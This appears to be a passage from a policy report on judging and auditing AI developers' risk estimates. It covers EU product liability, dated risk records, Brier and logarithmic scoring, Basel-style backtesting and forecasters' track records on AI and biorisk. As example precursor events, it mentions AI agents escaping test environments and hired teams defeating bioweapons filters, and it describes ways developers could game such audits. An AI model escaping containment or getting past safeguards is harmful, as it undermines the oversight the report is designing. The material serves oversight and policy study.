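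A court is more likely to overturn an AI estimate for ignoring relevant evidence than for making a debatable judgement. The Commission could probably defend a choice between two reasonable expert estimates, but it would struggle to defend multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards as though they were independent when its own file showed that they failed together. National courts review the decisions of national authorities under their own rules, which differ in how closely judges examine technical evidence.

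### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes much of the argument about reasonable care. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A company that carefully estimated a 1 in 100 million risk of a wrong dose is still liable if a defect in its assistant injures someone.

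A person injured by software rarely knows how it works, so the directive lets courts presume some of what the victim would otherwise have to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
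- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are "likely".

The company can rebut any of these. The last one also depends on a likelihood threshold, and the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. If it means more probable than not, it helps victims little in the many courts that already accept that standard as full proof. It would have to mean something lower to be useful there, while courts that normally require near-certainty could set it higher.

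The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance if researchers elsewhere had already published the problem. The developer should therefore record which outside work it searched.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Damage to property or data used only for work does not count. If a CV tool wrongly screens out a job applicant, the applicant has no claim and would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI, so each country's law still governs those claims.

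### The record to keep

A developer can prepare for all of these disputes by writing down its estimate before acting on it. A record for the cyberattack in the earlier example might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and decision | 12 January 2027, before the decision to release |
| Event and period | One cyberattack costing over $1 billion, with material help from the model, within 12 months of release |
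| Number and range | 1 in 1,000; plausible range 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Reasons | The risk model, its inputs and the assumption that contributes most to the result |
| Evidence then available | Test results, known incidents and outside research, with copies |
| Evidence missing | No tests with the safeguards under sustained attack |
| Precautions considered | Six more weeks of testing for $5 million; why the company accepted or rejected it |
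| Dissent | One engineer's estimate of 1 in 50, with her reasons and the reply |
| What would change the estimate | Any escape from the test environment; a successful run on a harder network |

The date matters most when someone later suspects that the developer wrote the file to suit the outcome. The developer can answer that suspicion by depositing a copy with an outside evaluator on the day it writes the file. The list of evidence lets a court or a blinded expert see the decision as it looked at the time, and a note of how things might have gone well would help jurors consider other outcomes.

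Company lawyers may advise against keeping such a file, because victims can obtain it. A note showing that an engineer put the risk at 1 in 50 and that the company declined to spend $5 million would hurt the company's case before a jury. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish companies more heavily when the companies had weighed the cost of safety against lives. But without a file, a court is freer to infer from the disaster that the company knew the risk was high. Under the EU directive, a court can presume a defect if the company fails to produce evidence. California also requires large developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten.

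Companies are more likely to leave out the last entry in the record than any other, because it commits them to act. If a developer has written that it will estimate the risk again after any escape from the test environment, an engineer who finds signs of an escape knows that a new estimate is required. If the company then continues testing without one, a court would have little need for the Hand formula to find it negligent.

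## Auditing whether estimates are calibrated

A dated file lets a court examine one estimate, but an auditor needs many estimates and a record of what happened to tell whether a developer's estimates are calibrated. Bank supervisors have checked risk models this way since the 1990s. Auditors cannot do the same for estimates of AI catastrophes because no such catastrophe has happened. They could instead score developers' forecasts of precursor events, which are smaller, more frequent events that could lead to a catastrophe, such as a safeguard failing or a model escaping from a test environment.

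### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard ones. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better in both formulas.

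| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance that testers will get past its bioweapons filter, a 50% chance that its next model will pass a certain test, and a 90% chance of at least one minor incident. The filter holds and the other two events happen. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.09, and the average logarithmic score is 0.30. If the filter had failed, the averages would have been 0.36 and 1.03.

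Both rules are "proper". *Foresight Arena*, a 2026 benchmark for AI forecasters, defines a proper rule as one that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. A developer that believes the chance of a filter failure is 10% and reports 10% can expect a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If it reports 5% to look safer, its expected score worsens to 0.0925. A developer scored only on how often its estimates fall on the right side of 50% has no reason to be exact, because it would get the same mark for reporting a 40% risk as 40% or as 1%.

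### Reading a calibration table

A calibration table groups forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the predicted events happened in each group. This one covers 360 forecasts by an imaginary developer.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 6 | 3% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 18 | 18% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 21 | 53% |
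| 90% | 20 | 18 | 17 | 85% |

The developer's estimates were well calibrated for events it considered likely or evenly balanced. But events to which it gave a 1% chance happened three times as often as it estimated. If those estimates had been right, six or more of these events would have happened only about 1 time in 60. An auditor who looked only at the bottom two rows would have missed this error, which matters most for AI law because the estimates that trigger duties for catastrophic risk are all low.

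A better forecaster can look worse in a calibration table. Paleka and colleagues use the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Someone who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five favourites wins, so events given 10% happen 20% of the time, which appears in the table as an error. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at 0.0085 for the informed observer and 0.0099 for the other, so an auditor needs a score as well as a table.

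### Why catastrophes defeat scoring

Ten developers operating for five years make 50 developer-years. If each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^50, or about 60%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance of no catastrophe is about 95%. A clean record is quite likely at either rate, so an auditor who began by thinking the two rates equally plausible should end up only about 61% confident in the lower one. To be 95% confident, the auditor would need about 325 developer-years without a catastrophe, or more than 32 years from the same ten developers. The risk would also have to stay constant while the models changed.

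Scoring makes this worse, because when no incident occurs, the developer with the lower estimate always gets the better score. After 50 years without an incident, a developer that said 0.1% has a better score than one that said 1%, under either rule, even if 1% was right.

A proper scoring rule would correct this in the long run, but the Brier score does so very weakly. It penalizes a wrong forecast, on average, by the square of the error. A developer that says 0.1% when the truth is 1% loses an average of 0.000081 per forecast, less than the 0.0001 it would lose by saying 51% about a coin toss. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and ordinary on the rest averages about 0.125, while one who is ordinary on the rare events and somewhat better than chance on the rest averages about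 0.1. Lower scores are better, so the second appears to be the better forecaster.

The logarithmic score penalizes errors at low probabilities more heavily. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds about 70 times as much to the expected penalty as saying 51% about a fair coin toss. An auditor would have to set a lowest permitted forecast, because a developer that says zero receives an infinite penalty if the event happens. Even then, an auditor can learn little from this or any other scoring rule if none of the forecast events has happened.

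### The traffic-light test for banks

Under banking law, regulators already enforce a test for risk estimates. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses from trading, and many use their own models to calculate part of it, which gives them a reason to underestimate their risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes common standards that countries put into their own rules. Its *Internal models approach* has a chapter on testing the models, in force since January 2023.

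Each day the bank states a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The supervisor counts an exception each time the actual loss is larger. An accurate model produces an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The bank falls in a green, amber or red zone depending on its number of exceptions. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, part of the Bahraini central bank's rulebook, applies the same test but calls the middle zone yellow.

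The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind the zones:

| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | Chance if losses exceed the estimate on 1% of days, as they should | Chance if on 2% of days | Chance if on 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 19% |
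| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 80% |

The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off reliably separates accurate models from inaccurate ones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 11% of accurate models and still accept 44% of models that fail twice as often as they should. A bank in the amber zone can therefore explain its result. A red result almost certainly means the model is wrong, and the supervisor either raises the multiplier automatically or forbids the bank to use the model.

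The increases are meant to correct the estimate as well as punish the bank. With five exceptions in 250 days, the bank's figure appears to cover only 98% of days. If losses follow a normal curve, the figure has to rise by about 13% to cover 99%, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. The committee also allowed for real losses being more extreme than a normal curve implies.

Several features of banking make this possible, and AI lacks most of them.

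| What the test needs | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent outcomes | A profit or loss every trading day | No catastrophes to count, though minor incidents and safeguard failures are common |
| The same event for everyone | A loss above the 99% estimate | Each developer chooses its own thresholds and many of its own tests |
| Outcomes that are hard to dispute | Market prices and accounts | The developer holds the logs and often decides what counts as an incident |
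| A forecast for every period | A missing figure counts as an exception | A developer can lawfully describe its risk as "low" |
| A consequence fixed in advance | More capital, or loss of the model | None |
| A fallback if the estimates fail | A standard formula for calculating capital | None |

If one of a bank's trading desks has more than 12 exceptions in a year, the bank has to fall back on the standard formula for that desk, so the supervisor can reject a model without closing the business. An AI regulator that rejected a developer's estimates would also need a substitute, such as a cautious default figure or a fixed set of safeguards.

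The test also has limits that would carry over to AI. It counts how often losses exceed the estimate but ignores by how much, so a bank can stay in the green zone and still suffer one ruinous loss. Its probabilities assume exceptions are independent, but bad days in financial markets tend to cluster. Above all, it checks a bank's estimate for a 1-in-100 day, and accuracy there is little evidence that the bank can estimate a 1-in-10,000 day.

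### An audit of precursor forecasts

An audit for AI developers could copy the parts of the Basel test that don't depend on daily prices. It might run like this:

1. Each quarter, a regulator publishes a list of questions that every large developer must answer. Each question defines an event, a period and a way of measuring the result.
2. Each developer files a probability for every question before the period starts. A missing answer receives the worst possible Brier score, which is 1.
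3. An outside body decides what happened, using tests it runs itself and logs it has the right to inspect.
4. The outside body scores each developer separately and all of them together, and publishes a calibration table.
5. Poor results have consequences fixed in advance, starting with a written explanation and ending with the regulator replacing the developer's estimates with its own.

| Kind of precursor | Example of a question | How the outside body settles it |
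|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure | Will a hired team get past the bioweapons filter within 40 hours of trying? | It hires the team |
| Test score | Will the next model take over a simulated company network in at least five of ten runs? | It runs the test |
| Incident count | Will more than three agents escape from test environments this quarter? | It inspects the logs |

Questions about test scores need particular care. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that a new version of a benchmark can change its scale, so a forecast made on the old version may have no clear answer on the new one. In the public record it audited, only seven AI systems had data on both computing resources and capabilities. A regulator would have to specify the benchmark version, tasks and computing budget when it published the question. The paper recommends testing forecasts against outcomes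 as one part of a broader set of measurements, so this kind of audit has some support among researchers.

Pooling forecasts across developers is necessary because one developer produces too few events. Five developers answering 20 questions a quarter would make 400 forecasts a year, more than the Basel test uses. But a pooled result can hide one bad estimator. Suppose each developer makes 50 forecasts at 1%, and four of them are right, but the fifth's events have a 5% chance. The pool would then average 4.5 events, and the actual count would often fall in the Basel green zone. The outside body should therefore publish individual results too, even though each is less certain.

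Pooled forecasts may also not be fully independent. If someone discovers a new way to trick language models, it may defeat all five developers' filters in the same week. Because those five failures would share a cause, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

Someone would have to write the questions and supervise the scoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an institution that would set baseline standards for auditors, check whether they comply, withdraw their credentials and fine them for serious violations. The proposal is for safety and security audits, but the same institution could do this work too. The paper also warns that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, which is a good reason to change the questions every quarter and keep the scoring rule constant.

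### Twenty forecasts, scored

Suppose four developers each file five forecasts for the first quarter. The outside body settles them in April and groups them by probability.

| Stated probability | Typical event | Forecasts | Expected | Happened | Brier total | Logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | An outsider gets into a store of model weights | 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.92 | 3.35 |
| 20% | A hired team defeats a filter | 6 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.44 | 4.11 |
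| 50% | A new model passes a hard cyber test | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.00 | 2.77 |
| 90% | At least one agent breaks a usage rule | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| All | | 20 | 5.4 | 8 | 3.38 | 10.45 |

The average Brier score is 3.38 ÷ 20, or 0.169, and the average logarithmic score is 0.52. Answering 50% every time would have given worse scores of 0.25 and 0.69, so the developers' estimates contained some information. The one event that happened despite a stated probability of 5% accounts for more than a quarter of both totals, which shows how strongly a single unexpected event can affect the result of a small audit.

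*Foresight Arena* describes how the meteorologist Allan Murphy, in 1973, split the Brier score into three parts. Here they are:

- uncertainty, 0.240: the score of someone who gave every event a 40% chance, the overall rate at which the events turned out to happen;
- reliability, 0.021: the penalty for the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies;
- resolution, 0.092: the credit for telling the likelier events from the less likely ones.

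The score is 0.240 + 0.021 − 0.092 = 0.169. The developers ranked risks well, but their main fault was understating them, since events happened more often than forecast in every row.

The evidence for that fault is still weak. If all 20 forecasts had been right and the events independent, eight or more events would have happened about 9% of the time. An accurate bank reaches the amber zone about as often, and in both cases the sensible response is to ask for an explanation and keep counting. If the pattern continued for 200 forecasts, with 80 events against an expected 54, a gap that large would very rarely arise by chance.

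### Gaming the audit

Developers could improve their scores without improving their estimates, most easily by adding questions with obvious answers. If the four developers also filed 80 forecasts of 1% for events that were never going to happen, their average Brier score would improve from 0.169 to 0.034. The regulator therefore has to choose the questions, and it should report results for each probability band.

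A regulator can also choose audit questions badly. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the 6,402 questions in one version of ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. An audit made up mostly of questions about whatever is easiest to count, such as blocked requests, would reveal little about a developer's judgement of biological or cyber risk.

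Developers can also exploit events that depend on one another. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether the next generation of models is a big advance, which has a 50% chance. An honest developer answers 50% ten times and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler answers 100% ten times and scores either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest developer half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote a contest winner from 2022 who admitted shaping his answers to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each one. A regulator should therefore compare each developer with a fixed standard over several periods, and should never reward a developer for coming first.

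If the outside body records some outcomes wrongly, a developer can get its best score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. Paleka and colleagues report an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool settled the questions in one dataset. Suppose the body gets 2% of outcomes wrong in either direction. If a developer correctly believes an event has a 0.1% chance, the body will record that event about 2.1% of the time, so the developer would score best by reporting 2.1%. Most of that figure would reflect the body's errors rather than the chance of the event. For rare events, a person therefore has to check every reported occurrence and a sample of the reported non-occurrences.

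A developer can also make a low forecast appear accurate by not looking for the event. If it forecasts few escapes from test environments and then cuts back its monitoring, it will record few. Basel supervisors count missing data as an exception, and an AI auditor could do the same for any period in which the required monitoring was off. Testing by outsiders also helps because the developer cannot stop them from finding a failure.

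Finally, the forecasts must be made before the outcomes are known. Testing a developer's risk model on last year's incidents does not meet this condition, because the people who build the model already know what happened. In two of the datasets that Paleka and colleagues examined, at least 3.8% and at least 10% of the questions required no forecasting, because a question could be included only if the event had already happened.

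### Forecasts that change the outcome

A risk forecast is meant to prompt action, and that action can make the forecast look wrong. Suppose a developer's staff give a 30% chance that outsiders will defeat a filter this quarter. Managers add a second filter, and nobody gets through. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better, while a forecast of 3% would have scored 0.0009. If managers judge staff by this score, staff will learn not to give warnings.

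Bank supervisors met the same difficulty. Traders buy and sell during the day, so the actual result may not match the portfolio for which the bank made its forecast. Supervisors therefore also require banks to calculate what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous evening's positions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision counts exceptions on both measures and uses the larger number.

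An AI auditor could keep a frozen copy of the model and its safeguards from the day of the forecast and have the hired team attack that copy. This would test the 30% forecast fairly even though the public used an improved version. The method works for safeguard failures and test scores, but not for incidents in public use, because the public doesn't use the frozen copy. For those incidents, the developer could file a new forecast whenever it changed its safeguards, and the auditor could score each forecast only for the days it covered.

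If a developer announced in January that its bioweapons filter had a 30% chance of failing by March, some people would be encouraged to try to break it. The auditor should therefore keep such forecasts secret until the period they cover is over.

### How well forecasters have done

The available track records show that careful, well-informed people make large errors about AI, in both directions.

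The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might affect biological risk. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

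Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, according to tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The condition the experts had set for the fivefold increase in risk had therefore practically been met when they were surveyed. A developer that planned its safeguards around their timetable would have introduced them far too late.

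The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score those figures for accuracy, but they show which measures the experts thought mattered.

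An earlier, broader exercise by the institute had a similar result for AI. In 2022 it collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 people, who were either experts or "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that now have answers. For four results on AI benchmarks and contests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

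The same people were too optimistic about clean energy technology, so they were not cautious about everything new. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably. A regulator could therefore require developers' estimates to be more accurate than a trend line, and could score the median of several staff members' estimates alongside the official figure.

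Forecasters made the opposite mistake when predicting practical skills instead of benchmark results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

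| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices could easily be due to chance. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the AI group, and the superforecasters' were the closest, at 16%. The samples were small, so the ranking of the forecasters is uncertain. The result also applies to models that are now well over a year old. Still, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. An audit that scored only one kind of forecast would give a developer the wrong correction for the other, so audits need questions about both.

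### Professional forecasters and AI systems

AI systems have become a cheap alternative to developers as a source of forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Its scores are based on the logarithmic rule, and zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

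The professionals still had an edge as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Combining forecasts helped only when the forecasters were good, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. The spring comparison, which Metaculus describes in more detail, used 99 shared questions, and its 95% confidence interval ranged from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to the bots leading by 2.4. A difference of a point or two in either direction could therefore be noise.

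The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from a separate comparison from July 2026. Paleka and colleagues warn that such results can overstate AI systems' forecasting ability if the systems can look up what people have already predicted. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots in its spring tournament, which makes its comparison more convincing.

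The main benefit of AI systems for an audit is that they provide a baseline. The outside body could put every question to several systems that have only public information and compare their scores with the developer's. The developer should do better because it knows about its unreleased models and its own near misses. If it repeatedly does worse, either its staff aren't using what they know or someone is lowering the estimates. But typical Metaculus questions concern events within a few months, such as car deliveries and stock-market filings, rather than catastrophes.

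### From precursors to catastrophes

The design assumes that someone who forecasts precursors well also estimates catastrophes well, but the best available data give little support for this. In the 2022 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and how high they rated the long-term dangers to humanity.

Accurate people might disagree about distant catastrophes because those questions are harder, and still be better at them than everyone else. But their disagreement means an auditor cannot pick the right catastrophe estimate by finding the people with the best scores. The laboratory forecasts have the same problem on a smaller scale. Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3% for everyone and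 0.18% for the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, but the middle half of those 15 people's estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

Good scores on precursor forecasts are weak evidence that a catastrophe estimate is right, but bad scores are stronger evidence that it is wrong. If a developer estimates that a filter fails 1% of the time when it actually fails 10% of the time, and uses the 1% as a factor in its catastrophe estimate, that estimate is ten times too low unless another error offsets it. The audit can test only the parts of a risk model that concern frequent events. It leaves other parts to judgement, such as how many people will attempt an attack and how many would die.

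The laboratory study also suggests a way to audit the link between trial results and risk estimates. Parry and colleagues asked people how different trial results would change their outbreak estimates. The median rose to 0.7% if AI gave a fivefold benefit and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. When people learned the actual, disappointing result of the first trial, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

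A regulator could require developers to make the same kind of commitment. A developer might write in January, "If the hired team defeats our filter, our yearly estimate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 300." If the filter fails in February and the estimate stays at 1 in 1,000, the auditor can ask why without waiting for a catastrophe.

The experts' answers show why such a check is needed. In 2025 the median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the laboratory-problem test. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, o3 had already matched them, but the median estimate in that survey was still 0.3%. The two surveys used different panels and defined the outbreak differently, so the answers may not be inconsistent. It may also be that experts say a warning sign would raise their estimates, but don't raise them when it appears.

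### Whether any law requires it

None of the AI laws and bills covered so far appears to require anyone to score developers' or evaluators' past probability estimates against outcomes. The EU AI Act's test thresholds apply to a system's performance, not to the accuracy of the provider's earlier estimates. In California and New York, a developer can summarise its risks without giving any numbers, which leaves no estimates to score. In Illinois, a developer can pass the yearly audit even if its forecasts are very inaccurate.

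The FRONTIER Act comes closest to judging estimators by results, since an evaluator could lose its licence for wrongly verifying models, but this test is crude. A well-calibrated evaluator that is 95% sure about each of 20 models should expect to be wrong about one of them. A rule that punished a single error would remove good evaluators along with bad ones, or lead them all to warn about everything. The Basel zones avoid this by allowing for the number of errors an accurate estimator would make.

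There is also no common measure to enforce yet. Anterola and colleagues note that no existing legal instrument can enforce even a shared capability threshold across companies, and they see the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 as possible routes to one. Either could also include a duty to file forecasts.

New York's regulator might be able to add such a duty by rule, without further legislation, and so might the Under Secretary if the FRONTIER Act passed. A Californian developer could also promise scored forecasts in its own safety framework, and SB 53 would then require it to keep that promise. But the developer would have little commercial reason to make the promise unless its competitors did too.
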